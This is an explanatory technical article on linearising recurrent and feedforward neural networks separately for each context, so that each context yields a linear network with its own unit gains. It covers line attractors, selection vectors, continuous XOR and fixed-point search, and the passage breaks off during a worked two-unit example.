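# Gain-modulated linear networks and context-by-context linearisation of neural networks

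## Basic ideas: units, gain, context and linear approximation

A neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards. Even so, a trained network can treat the same input quite differently in different contexts. For example, given a cloud of coloured moving dots, it may report their direction after one cue and their colour after another. Context-by-context linearisation is a way of finding out how the network does this. The analyst fixes the context, replaces the network with a linear network that behaves almost identically in that context, and compares the linear networks for different contexts. These linear networks share one set of weights and differ only in how sensitive each unit is. A gain-modulated linear network is built this way from the start, with fixed weights, linear units and sensitivities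 that depend on the context.

The method comes mostly from computational neuroscience, where researchers train artificial networks as models of brain circuits. Its tools come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a rule.

### Units and networks

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve g:

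y = g(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + b)

This is a drastic simplification of a nerve cell. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) note in their survey of neural models, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, that the simplification omits most of what makes a real neuron a dynamical system, in exchange for learning that works at large scale.

The total before the curve is the unit's activation, and the output after the curve is its activity. Much writing on machine learning instead uses "activation" for the output. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after* (Pagan, Valente and colleagues, 2023) describes a biological reading in which the activation corresponds to a neuron's membrane potential and the activity to its firing rate. A common choice of curve is tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, which is S-shaped, rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. Another is the rectifier,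 max(x, 0), which outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged.

In a feedforward network the signal passes through once. With one layer of units, an input u, weight matrices W and C, and a list of biases b, the output is

y = C g(Wu + b)

where g acts on each unit separately. Such a network has no memory, and the same input always gives the same output. A recurrent network feeds its units' activities back to them at the next time step. If x(k) is the list of activations at step k and r(k) the list of activities, then

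x(k+1) = W r(k) + u(k) + c, with r(k) = g(x(k))

Here u(k) is the changing external input as it arrives at each unit, and c is an input that stays constant for a whole run. Pagan and Valente's note uses c to define context as a signal that stays constant while other inputs vary and that determines how the network should use them. Like the other inputs, it adds a number to each unit's total.

### Gain

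A unit's gain is the slope of its input-output curve at its current activation. A small change in activation is multiplied by the gain to give the change in activity. Neuroscientists use the word in much the same way. *Subtractive, divisive and non-monotonic gain control in feedforward nets linearized by noise* defines gain as the slope of the curve that relates a neuron's firing rate to its input current.

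The slope of tanh at x is 1 − tanh²(x). Suppose a unit receives a constant input and then an additional small signal of 0.1.

| Constant input | Activity before the signal | Gain | Change in activity when 0.1 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.006 |

At a constant input of 2, the unit is close to its ceiling and barely responds to the signal, even though the signal and its weight are the same in every row. A constant input of −2 would reduce the response just as much, because the curve is as flat near its floor as near its ceiling. The rectifier's gain can only be 0 or 1, so a constant input can switch a unit off completely.

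Some models control gain with a separate parameter. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* writes the unit as y = σ(g wᵀx + b), where σ is the response curve and g is now a number that multiplies the weighted input. Changing g makes the response steeper or shallower, while changing b only shifts the curve sideways. Because the curve is bent, that shift also changes the slope at a given input, so an ordinary network can change its gains without a separate gain parameter.

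### Linear maps and why they are easy

A map is linear if doubling the input doubles the output, and if the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone. This second property, superposition, makes linear systems tractable because measuring the response to each input separately is enough to predict the response to every combination of them and to write the whole map as a matrix. Superposition does not generally hold in nonlinear networks, so separate measurements may not predict the combined response.

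A linear system in continuous time follows dr/dt = Mr, where r is the state. A right eigenvector of M is a direction ρ that M stretches or shrinks without turning, so Mρ = λρ, where λ is the eigenvalue. A state that starts along ρ stays along it and changes in size as exp(λt). It decays if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and stays where it is if λ is zero. In a network that moves in discrete steps, the size changes as λᵏ after k steps, so the eigenvalue for staying put is 1. Complex eigenvalues give oscillations. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, that decay, expansion, oscillation and mixtures of these in different directions are nearly all a linear system can produce.

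Each eigenvalue λ also has a left eigenvector, a vector s for which sᵀM = λsᵀ. The right eigenvector gives the direction of a pattern of activity. The dot product of s with a state, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how much of that pattern the state contains. The two eigenvectors point the same way in a symmetric matrix, but generally not in the matrices that describe trained networks.

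### Replacing a curve by a straight line

Any smooth curve looks straight from close up. Linearisation applies this to a whole network at once. Let the network's rule of motion be dx/dt = F(x), pick a state x₀, and consider a small displacement δ from it:

F(x₀ + δ) ≈ F(x₀) + Jδ

The matrix J is the Jacobian, the many-unit equivalent of a slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the motion of unit i changes with the state of unit j. The omitted terms shrink with the square of the displacement from x₀, so the approximation is good near x₀ and can be bad far from it.

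The best places to do this are fixed points, states at which F(x₀) = 0 and the network, left alone, would stay for ever. There the constant term vanishes and a purely linear system remains. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, built a general method for trained networks on this observation, and they illustrate it with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

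The system has three fixed points. At (1, ½) and (−1, −½), both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1, so the system returns after any small disturbance. At (0, 0), the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the system approaches this point along one direction and leaves it along another. This saddle point lies on the boundary between the regions that lead to each stable state. Linearising around the fixed points gives three linear systems that together explain most of the nonlinear system's behaviour.

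No one can find the fixed points of a large network by algebra, so Sussillo and Barak use a computer to search for states that minimise the network's squared speed, starting from states the network visits while it works. The search also finds slow points, where the network drifts slowly enough for linearisation to remain useful. In a 1,000-unit network they trained to remember three binary digits, the method found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible memory, and most of the others were saddles that governed transitions between memories.

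If the external input changes by a small amount δu, the linearised network obeys dδ/dt = Aδ + Bδu, where A is the Jacobian with respect to the state and B is the Jacobian with respect to the input. Both matrices depend on the operating point, the state around which the analyst linearises. Vyas and colleagues point out that a constant or slowly varying contextual input can move the operating point, which can change both how the network evolves on its own and how it responds to other inputs.

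### Two streams of evidence and a cue

The standard test case is a task in which two streams of noisy evidence arrive together, each pointing towards one of two answers with varying strength, and a cue indicates which stream to use. The right answer is the sign of the accumulated evidence in that stream, whatever the other stream contains. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, gave the task to monkeys, using the motion and colour of dots as the streams, and trained a recurrent network on an analogous version. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, adapted it for rats, using the location and pitch of sound pulses as the streams.

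The task given to networks is nearly the same as the original. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a network of 256 tanh units receives a motion signal and a colour signal, each with one of seven strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, and a cue of +1 for "attend to motion" or −1 for "attend to colour". Other versions code the cue as a pair of inputs, one on and one off, or ask for the running total instead of a final choice. A linear network cannot solve any of these versions, because the cue can only add to the effect of the evidence, not change it.

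The task also requires the network to remember the accumulated evidence between pulses. The usual proposal is that it does this with a line attractor, a line of stable or nearly stable states. Position along the line represents the accumulated evidence. A pulse in favour of one answer moves the state a little way in one direction, a pulse for the other answer moves it back, and between pulses it stays put. In the linearised dynamics, a line attractor corresponds to a single eigenvalue of zero, with all other eigenvalues having negative real parts. The right eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue, ρ, points along the line. The left eigenvector, s, which Mante and colleagues named the selection vector, determines the lasting effect of an input. If a pulse pushes the network by i, then once the other patterns have decayed, the state has moved along the line by s·i, with s scaled so that s·ρ = 1.

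The system dr₁/dt = r₂, dr₂/dt = −r₂ shows why the two eigenvectors need separate names. Every state with r₂ = 0 is a fixed point, so the r₁ axis is a line attractor, and its selection vector is s = (1, 1). If an input pushes the state off the line by (0, 1), r₁ doesn't change at first, but r₂ feeds into r₁ as it decays, and the state settles one unit further along the line. If the input is (1, −1) instead, the state immediately moves one unit along the line, but the decay of r₂ brings it all the way back. The dot products of these inputs with s are 1 and 0, which equal the final displacements along the line. How far an input initially moves the state along the line is therefore a poor guide to its lasting effect.

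Real networks only approximate this picture. Exact integration needs fine tuning, and the line in a trained network is typically a row of separate fixed or slow points that ends in two stable states, one for each choice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) rightly notes that such a curve of slow points is not an attractor in the strict mathematical sense. The picture still describes trained networks well. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), every network trained in the standard way formed one such line per context, regardless of its starting weights. Networks that oscillate instead appeared only when training included a penalty designed to push it towards other solutions.

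### The central idea

The cue moves each unit to another point on its curve, where the slope may differ. The weights stay the same, but the network now acts on small inputs like a different linear map.

The smallest example needs two tanh units. The first receives stream a with weight 1, the second receives stream b with weight 1, and the output is the sum of their activities. One cue adds 0 to the first unit's input and 2 to the second's, and the other cue does the reverse. For small signals, the output changes by about a + 0.07b under the first cue and 0.07a + b under the second, so each cue gives the relevant stream about fourteen times the weight of the other. In a recurrent network, the units also drive one another, so the operating point is the state the whole network settles into under the cue, and the gains scale signals between units as well as those from outside. A cue can therefore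 change what the network does with evidence after it has arrived.

Researchers linearise a network whose weights they already have mainly because the weights alone don't explain how it works. Running the trained network on an input shows only its response to that input. In the linearised version, a single vector, s, gives the lasting effect of every small pulse in a given context, and comparing s and i between contexts shows where the switch takes place. Linear models also help when there are no weights to inspect. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted them directly to recordings from monkeys and accurately reproduced the activity within each context.

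The linear approximation is local, and its errors accumulate over time. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports these errors for an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory gates, trained to classify text as positive or negative. Linearising the network around the nearest fixed point predicted its next state with an error of about 10%. Over many steps, these errors made the predicted trajectory diverge from the network's actual one, so no single linear system could approximate that network over a whole text.

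## Why switching by context cannot be done by a linear network

The cue in the two-stream task must change how the evidence affects the answer, but no input to a linear network can change the effect of another. The simplest task with this requirement is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true only when its two input bits differ.

### From exclusive-or to a graded input

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the four cases are the corners of a square, with the two true cases diagonally opposite each other. A linear classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and outputs "true" when the score is positive. At the true corners, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the weighted terms cancel and the two scores add up to 2b. At the false corners, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the scores also add up to 2b. That sum would have to be positive for the true corners and not positive for the false ones, so no choice of weights and bias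 works. The two classes are not linearly separable, meaning that no straight line has both true corners on one side and both false corners on the other. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) credits Minsky and Papert (1969) with showing that discrete XOR needs at least one hidden layer (a layer of nonlinear units between input and output).

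A linear fit is useless here even as an approximation. If the target is +1 for true and −1 for false, it equals −x₁x₂. When all four cases are equally common, neither bit is correlated with that product, so the least-squares weights are both zero. Many rules that animals learn in experiments have this form. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* describes them as rules in which each stimulus alone, and each context alone, predicts both responses equally well, so only the combination determines the correct response.

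Now replace one bit by a graded input u and let the other be a context c of +1 or −1. Dropping the minus sign, which only swaps the names of the answers, gives continuous XOR:

y = cu

The target output is the input u in context c = +1 and −u in context c = −1. A linear network that receives u and c can only compute y = αu + βc + γ. Switching c from −1 to +1 changes this output by 2β whatever the value of u, but changes the target by 2u, so no fixed β can match the target for every input. Adding linear layers doesn't help, because a stack of linear layers is still one linear map.

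Networks usually receive their context in just this way, as extra entries in the list of inputs. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, point out that within a single layer this allows only an additive interaction. They compare it with a layer that multiplies the context z by the other inputs x:

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

Here W is a three-dimensional array of weights, U and V are ordinary matrices, and b is a bias. For any fixed z, this is a linear layer with weight matrix zᵀW + V and a constant added. Networks of ordinary nonlinear units can approximate the same products, but they sometimes need many more parameters. Jayakumar and colleagues counted the parameters needed to reach a set error on gating and dot products. The number seemed to grow exponentially with input size for ordinary networks and quadratically for multiplicative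 ones. For plain sums, the ordinary network was the better choice.

### Two streams: a linear part plus a product

In the two-stream task the target is u₁ when c = +1 and u₂ when c = −1. One formula covers both contexts:

y = (u₁ + u₂)/2 + c(u₁ − u₂)/2

The average of the streams is linear and does not depend on the context. The remaining term is continuous XOR applied to half the difference between the streams. For example, if u₁ = 0.4 and u₂ = −0.2, the average is 0.1 and half the difference is 0.3. Adding half the difference to the average gives 0.4, which is u₁, and subtracting it from the average gives −0.2, which is u₂.

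Suppose the streams are independent of each other and of the context, each with mean zero and variance σ², and the two contexts are equally frequent. The target then has variance σ², half from the average of the streams and half from the product. The product is uncorrelated with u₁, u₂ and c, so a linear network can't recover any of it. The best linear answer is therefore the average, which explains half the variance. Adding c as a linear input doesn't help, because its least-squares weight is zero.

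*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) gives an example where both inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each input has variance 1/3 and covariance 1/6 with the target, so a linear network converges to the weights [1/2, 1/2]. With a separate gated pathway for each context, the weights become [1, 0] in one context and [0, 1] in the other, which solves the task exactly.

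The explained share is one half when the streams are uncorrelated and the two contexts are equally common. If the streams have correlation r, their average explains a share (1 + r)/2, which rises with r because the streams differ less. The linear network can also do better when one stream is relevant more often, by giving that stream more weight. If that stream is relevant on a share p of trials, the best weights are [p, 1 − p] and the explained share is p² + (1 − p)². For continuous XOR, the corresponding share is (2p − 1)².

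| Share of trials in the commoner context | Best linear weights, two streams | Variance explained, two streams | Variance explained, continuous XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | [0.5, 0.5] | 50% | 0% |
| 70% | [0.7, 0.3] | 58% | 16% |
| 90% | [0.9, 0.1] | 82% | 64% |

A network that has not learned to switch can thus score fairly well, especially if it only has to report the sign of the relevant evidence. The sign of the average is correct whenever the streams agree, or when they disagree but the relevant one is stronger. For independent, symmetric, continuous strengths, this happens on 75% of trials. With the seven strengths used in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, and ignoring noise, it happens on about 79% of the trials where the relevant strength isn't zero. Trials on which the streams conflict are a much better test, because the averaging rule is right on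 only half of them.

People also seem to tend towards this rule. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reanalysed an experiment in which participants decided whether to plant trees in one of two gardens. Leafiness determined the reward in the north garden and branchiness in the south. Participants who had trained on the gardens in random alternation did worse at test than those who had trained on one garden at a time. The irrelevant feature influenced their choices more, and a model with a single diagonal boundary for both gardens fitted their choices better than the other group's.

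A linear classifier can solve XOR if a third input already carries the answer. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) added an input to XOR that was +Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so that a flat boundary could separate the classes for any Δ above zero. But the paper's network of 128 rectifiers switched to a nonlinear boundary once Δ fell below about 0.82. A nonlinear solution in a trained network therefore does not prove that the task required one.

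### What makes one input the context

The function y = cu is linear in u for fixed c and linear in c for fixed u. The two-stream target is also a straight-line function of c when both streams are held fixed, with slope (u₁ − u₂)/2. The algebra therefore does not determine which variable is the context, and an analyst could hold the evidence fixed and call that the context instead.

Context and evidence differ in how the task uses them. In most experiments the context stays constant for a whole trial, takes only two or three values, and arrives as an explicit cue. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the context input comes on alone, before any evidence. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, the cue lasts the whole trial while the stimuli are brief, and the network must give its answer along the same readout direction in every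 context. The fixed readout matters because, if it could change with the cue, a linear network could carry both streams to the output, and whatever chose the readout would do the switching.

Of the three features, the method needs only constancy. Having few values is convenient because it leaves fewer linear networks to compare, but y = cu is linear in u for every fixed c between −1 and 1. The source of the signal doesn't matter either. Constancy alone isn't enough, however. In y = u + c, the signal c could stay fixed for an hour and would still only shift the output, without changing the effect of u. The definition of context therefore also requires the signal to determine how the network should use its other inputs. The signal only has to be constant relative to those inputs, so a cue that changes every two seconds is constant enough if the evidence changes every few milliseconds.

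### Weak cues and unannounced contexts

When the cue lies between its usual values, the two-stream formula mixes the streams. Setting c = 0.5 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and c = 0 gives the plain average. A task could well require such mixtures, and c would still be a context.

A network trained only at c = +1 and c = −1 need not behave this way in between. Two rectifiers are enough to compute continuous XOR exactly for inputs between −1 and 1:

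y = max(u + c, 0) + max(−u − c, 0) − 1

Each cue switches off one of the units, so the output is u in one context and −u in the other. At c = 0, the product cu would be zero for every input, but the network computes |u| − 1, which isn't linear in u. Its behaviour in the two trained contexts doesn't reveal this, so an analyst has to examine intermediate cues directly instead of interpolating.

Weak cues also arise from uncertainty. Suppose a cue indicates the relevant stream correctly with probability q. The guess with the smallest expected squared error gives weight q to the indicated stream and 1 − q to the other. Because the target is linear in c, this guess can be found by replacing the unknown context with its expected value, which is 2q − 1 in favour of the indicated stream. When q = 1/2, the cue carries no information and the best guess is the average of the two streams. Flesch and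 colleagues saw a similar progression when they blurred the task cue by mixing in cues from earlier trials. The more they blurred it during training, the further their networks moved from one boundary per task towards a single diagonal boundary, and the fewer hidden units responded to just one task.

Outside the laboratory there is often no cue at all. *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* distinguishes two reasons why the context must be inferred. Information about it may be unreliable, for instance because of noise, or incomplete, because the feature that identifies the context is somewhere else or appeared earlier. *Structuring the World* treats inference as the normal case, since people rarely know for certain that the context has changed. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) describes a model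 that infers a discrete hidden context from the observations and uses it to modulate a network.

An inferred context fits the definition as long as the estimate stays constant while the inputs it governs vary. In reversal tasks, the rewarded choice changes without warning. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* reports that macaques track the transitions between hidden states, and that activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, continually follows the probability of a reversal. Such an estimate may be nearly constant within one trial but change considerably over twenty, and no single linear map describes the response while the estimate is changing.

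The definition fails when the supposed context is a property of the input it governs. The absolute value |u| equals cu if c is the sign of u, so formally it is continuous XOR. But holding c constant confines u to one side of zero, so the input can no longer vary freely. If the sign of u counted as a context, so would every bend in every function, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

### Reversing a Go/Nogo rule

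In a Go/Nogo task, an animal responds to one stimulus and withholds its response to another. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) studies a version with two contexts, based on an earlier experiment. In context A, stimulus A means Go and stimulus B means Nogo. In context B, the meanings are reversed.

Let a and b be the strengths of the two stimuli, one of them 1 and the other 0. The target is a in context A and b in context B, as in the two-stream task. Since a + b is always 1, the average (a + b)/2 is always 1/2, and a linear network explains none of the variance when contexts and stimuli are equally frequent. The stimulus and the context are now both binary, so swapping them leaves the function unchanged. They differ only in timing, because the context cue is present throughout the trial and puts the network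 into a particular state before the stimulus arrives.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed a network for this task by adding two structured patterns to random recurrent weights. Each pattern detects one of the stimuli and pushes activity in the direction that produces a response. The network starts in the lower of two stable states, and a Go stimulus makes it jump to the upper one. The context cue raises the threshold for the jump along the irrelevant pattern, so stimulus A triggers a response in context A but leaves the network in its lower state in context B. A linear map per context could solve this task, but this network solves it with a jump that a linear approximation around the starting state would miss.

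### Tasks that stay nonlinear within each context

Fixing the context doesn't make every task linear. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also used a version of the two-stream task in which the network must respond only if the average strength of the relevant feature exceeds 0.5. Within a context, the target is flat up to the threshold and then jumps. If the network must instead report the sign of the evidence, the target jumps at zero. No linear map has a jump, but both tasks need a nonlinear step only at the end. One linear network per context can accumulate the relevant evidence, and a fixed threshold can convert the total into an answer.

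*Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) gives a harder case, in which a network of spiking neurons computes XOR in one context and AND in the other. A single spike at the start of the trial sets the context. Two input neurons then each fire at 5 milliseconds for "+" or at 10 for "−", and the network must respond with a spike at 15 or 20 milliseconds. The example network learned this in 53 cycles through all eight combinations of context and inputs. The cue ends before the inputs arrive, so the constant context can only be the trace that the cue leaves in the network.

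With the inputs written as +1 and −1, thresholding the linear score x₁ + x₂ − 1 at zero computes AND. XOR fails even with a threshold, because it gives opposite corners of the square the same label, and no straight line can separate the two pairs. No single linear map can therefore solve the XOR context, however accurately the analyst measures the gains there.

If the context is divided further by also fixing one of the XOR bits, the target is linear in the other bit, so two linear maps can together compute what one could not. Jarvis and colleagues divide it further still, with a gated network that solves XOR using a separate linear pathway for each of the four examples. Each pathway then has only one answer to reproduce, so the set of linear maps amounts to a lookup table. Context-by-context linearisation is informative when each map covers many different inputs.

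## Turning a nonlinear network into one linear network per context

To linearise a network for each context, the analyst holds the context input constant, finds a state in which the network remains while no evidence arrives, measures the slope of each unit's input-output curve at that state, and combines these slopes with the network's weights. Finding the state takes most of the effort in a recurrent network but is trivial in a feedforward network, which has no feedback.

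### One hidden layer

Suppose that a context input c joins the bias in a feedforward network with one hidden layer:

y = C g(Wu + b + c)

Without evidence (u = 0), the hidden units have activations b + c. A small input u changes these activations by Wu. Each unit multiplies its own change by its gain, and the output weights C add up the results:

y ≈ y₀ + C D W u

Here y₀ is the output without evidence, and D is the gain matrix, which holds the slope of each unit's curve at b + c. D is diagonal because each unit's curve acts only on that unit's activation. If the evidence varies around a nonzero average, the slopes should be those at that average.

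The effective weight from input j to output i is the sum of Cᵢₖ Dₖₖ Wₖⱼ over all hidden units k. Each hidden unit provides one path from input to output with a fixed strength CᵢₖWₖⱼ, and the context changes the effective weight only by scaling each path by Dₖₖ. The context also changes y₀, by the same amount for every input.

Two tanh units can approximate continuous XOR. The first receives u with weight 1, the second receives it with weight −1, and the output is the sum of their activities. Context A adds 2 to the second unit's input and leaves the first's unchanged, and context B does the reverse. The gains in context A are therefore about 1 and 0.07, so the effective weight is 1 − 0.07 = 0.93 in context A and 0.07 − 1 = −0.93 in context B. When u = 0, the output is 0.96 in both contexts, so an output bias of −0.96 removes this offset. With the bias, the network outputs 0.092 for u = 0.1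 in context A, and the linear formula predicts 0.093.

With rectifiers, the match can be exact. In the two-rectifier network for continuous XOR, one rectifier has a gain of 1 and the other a gain of 0, and these gains swap when the context changes. The effective weight is therefore exactly 1 in the first context and −1 in the second, for every input between −1 and 1.

### Finding the operating point of a recurrent network

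From here on, x̂ and r̂ stand for a recurrent network's full activations and activities, which leaves plain x and r free for small displacements. In a context with constant input c, a fixed point x̂₀ has to satisfy

x̂₀ = W g(x̂₀) + c

The easiest way to find such a state is to switch the context input on, keep the evidence off and run the network until it stops changing. *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks* (Pagan, Valente and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every run begins this way, long enough before the first evidence pulse for the network to settle.

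Settling only finds stable points, however. Sussillo and Barak point out that running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel the state in every direction, but that neither approach finds saddles. Their search for the slowest states finds all three kinds by minimising half the squared speed,

q(x̂) = ½|F(x̂)|²

where F is the network's rate of change, or in discrete time the difference between the next state and the current one. The gradient of q is JᵀF, where J is the Jacobian, so an optimiser can follow it downhill from any starting state.

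Different starting states lead to different minima, so Sussillo and Barak ran the search from 600 of the states their three-digit memory network visited. The optimiser can also get stuck, because JᵀF can be zero at a state where F is not. They therefore accepted a result as a fixed point only if q fell to about the optimiser's tolerance, which they set at 10⁻³⁰ for this network.

Sussillo and Barak use a system of two variables to illustrate how a slow point can stand in for a fixed point:

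dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a) and dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The system has two fixed points when a is negative. They merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive. For small positive a, the speed still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where both variables change slowly, at a rate of −a/2. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2. (Sussillo and Barak print −√2 for the second, but the entries of their matrix give −2.) The state therefore falls quickly onto a diagonal line and drifts slowly along it, much as it would near a true line attractor.

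At such a slow point, the linear system keeps a constant term:

dδ/dt = Jδ + F(x̂₀)

The term F(x̂₀) acts like a weak constant input. Sussillo and Barak give two conditions for the linear part to be a fair description: Jδ must be larger than F(x̂₀) and larger than the omitted quadratic term. At a fixed point, F(x̂₀) is zero, so only the second condition limits the displacement δ. At a slow point, δ must be large enough for Jδ to exceed F(x̂₀) but small enough for the quadratic term to stay below Jδ.

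How slow a point must be to serve as a fixed point depends on the task. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to remember two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with q below 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a speed below about 0.014 per unit of time, and only two true fixed points. When Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds without input, its state visibly drifted across the sheet. But the trial they compared with these runs lasted about 30 seconds, and over that time the sheet effectively acted as a set of fixed points. The sheet persisted, though degraded, when they added random noise to the recurrent weights.

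### Which inputs to leave on

The search for fixed points has to treat the context and the evidence differently. In the memory and averaging tasks, Sussillo and Barak switched all inputs off, since the inputs were brief pulses and they wanted to know what the network did between them. A third network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by the level of a constant input. They kept this input on during the search because each level defined its own dynamical system, with fixed points that did not exist without the input.

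For every frequency there was a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, fairly far from the states the network visited, but the frequency of the linearised system still closely matched the target in all 51 cases. Sussillo and Barak also found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along every trajectory. The constant input in this task plays the same role as a context cue, so in a context-dependent task the search for fixed points should be run with the cue on and the evidence off.

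In their rat study, Pagan and colleagues applied this procedure to 1,000 trained networks of 100 tanh units each. They set the two context inputs to (1, 0) for the location context or (0, 1) for the pitch context, set both streams of evidence to zero, and searched for fixed points. From the fixed points along each context's line attractor, they used the one whose output was closest to zero, the value that is neutral between the two answers. The gains can differ along the line because each point is a different network state, but the other fixed points gave mostly similar linear systems.

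### Deriving the linear system

The operating point determines the gain matrix, whose j-th diagonal entry is Dⱼⱼ = g′(x̂₀ⱼ). For tanh units, this entry is 1 minus the square of the unit's activity at the fixed point.

The network's full rule in terms of activations is

x̂(k+1) = W g(x̂(k)) + u(k) + c

Let x = x̂ − x̂₀ be the displacement from the operating point. Subtracting the fixed-point equation, x̂₀ = W g(x̂₀) + c, gives

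x(k+1) = W[g(x̂₀ + x(k)) − g(x̂₀)] + u(k)

The bracket is the change in the units' activities. For small displacements it is approximately Dx(k), which gives the activation form of the linear network:

x(k+1) = WDx(k) + u(k)

The context input c has cancelled out of the equation. It now has an effect only through D, because it helped set the state at which the slopes were measured.

The same network has an equally valid rule in terms of activities:

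r̂(k+1) = g(W r̂(k) + u(k) + c)

Let r = r̂ − r̂₀. The total inside the curve now differs from x̂₀ by Wr(k) + u(k), and each unit multiplies this difference by its gain. The result is the activity form:

r(k+1) = DWr(k) + Du(k)

The two equations look different because they measure the signal at different points. WD multiplies each column of the weight matrix by the gain of the sending unit, whereas DW multiplies each row by the gain of the receiving unit. A displacement in activation has not yet passed through the unit's curve, so the gain applies to what the unit sends. A displacement in activity has already passed through the curve, so the gain applies to whatever the unit receives next, including the external input.

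### How the two forms correspond

To first order, the displacements obey r = Dx. Multiplying the activation form by D from the left turns it into the activity form:

Dx(k+1) = DWDx(k) + Du(k), which is r(k+1) = DWr(k) + Du(k)

Every trajectory of one linear system is therefore a trajectory of the other in different coordinates. The same holds for the output. If the readout weights w act on the activities, a single pulse u changes the output n + 1 steps later by

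wᵀ(DW)ⁿDu = wᵀD(WD)ⁿu

These are the same matrices in the same order, with the brackets in different places.

The eigenvectors correspond too. Suppose that sᵣ is a left eigenvector of DW with eigenvalue λ, so that sᵣᵀDW = λsᵣᵀ. Multiplying on the right by D gives (sᵣᵀD)WD = λ(sᵣᵀD), which makes sᵣᵀD a left eigenvector of WD with the same eigenvalue. A similar step works for the right eigenvectors. In the note, Pagan and colleagues summarise the two results as

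sₓᵀ = sᵣᵀD and ρₓ = D⁻¹ρᵣ

where the subscript x marks the activation form and r the activity form. The two gain matrices cancel in the dot product, so sₓ·ρₓ = sᵣ·ρᵣ, and a selection vector with the right scaling in one form has it in the other. The lasting effect of a pulse is sₓ·u in the activation form and sᵣ·(Du) in the activity form, and both equal sᵣᵀDu.

The note assumes that the curve g is invertible, but an inactive rectifier has zero gain, so D⁻¹ does not exist. The correspondence still holds for every nonzero eigenvalue, because Wρᵣ/λ is a right eigenvector of WD and can be computed without D⁻¹. This includes the eigenvalue of 1 that a discrete-time line attractor requires.

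Many studies write the network in continuous time instead. The supplement to the rat study by Pagan and colleagues gives the two linear forms as

τ dx/dt = −x + WDx + u and τ dr/dt = −r + DWr + Du

where τ is a time constant and u is again the evidence input. The extra terms −x and −r subtract 1 from every eigenvalue (before division by τ), which is why a line attractor's eigenvalue is 0 here instead of 1. The value of τ affects only the speed, not the fixed points or the eigenvectors. Pagan and colleagues could therefore train their networks with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and analyse them with one of 100, to match the slower changes in neural recordings.

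A single diagonal gain matrix is only available when each unit applies one fixed curve to one total. In a GRU (gated recurrent unit), parts of the network multiply one another, and no single slope describes a unit. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, use the more general expansion

h(t) ≈ F(hᵉ, uᵉ) + J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp Δu(t)

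Here h is the network's state, F now gives the whole next state, and hᵉ and uᵉ are the state and input at the expansion point. The recurrent Jacobian J_rec replaces DW, and the input Jacobian J_inp replaces D together with the input weights. The context can still change both Jacobians, but not necessarily through one number per unit.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also needed a variant for contexts too brief for the network to settle. After a word such as "not", the network is away from any fixed point and already moving back towards one. They therefore linearised only the response to the next word, for a single step from that state, and did not linearise the dependence on h.

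### A two-unit example

We can work through both forms by hand with a network of two units. Its recurrent weights are W = mnᵀ, with m = (2/3, 2/3) and n = (1, 1), so all four weights equal 2/3. W has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. Evidence enters through the weights b = (1, −1), so a pulse of size 1 raises the first unit's activation by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. The gains are (1, 0.5) in context A and (0.5, 1) in context B.

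The first thing to check is that the network can hold a value. A rank-one matrix has at most one eigenvalue other than zero, and for both WD and DW it is

nᵀDm = 1 × 1 × 2/3 + 1 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 1

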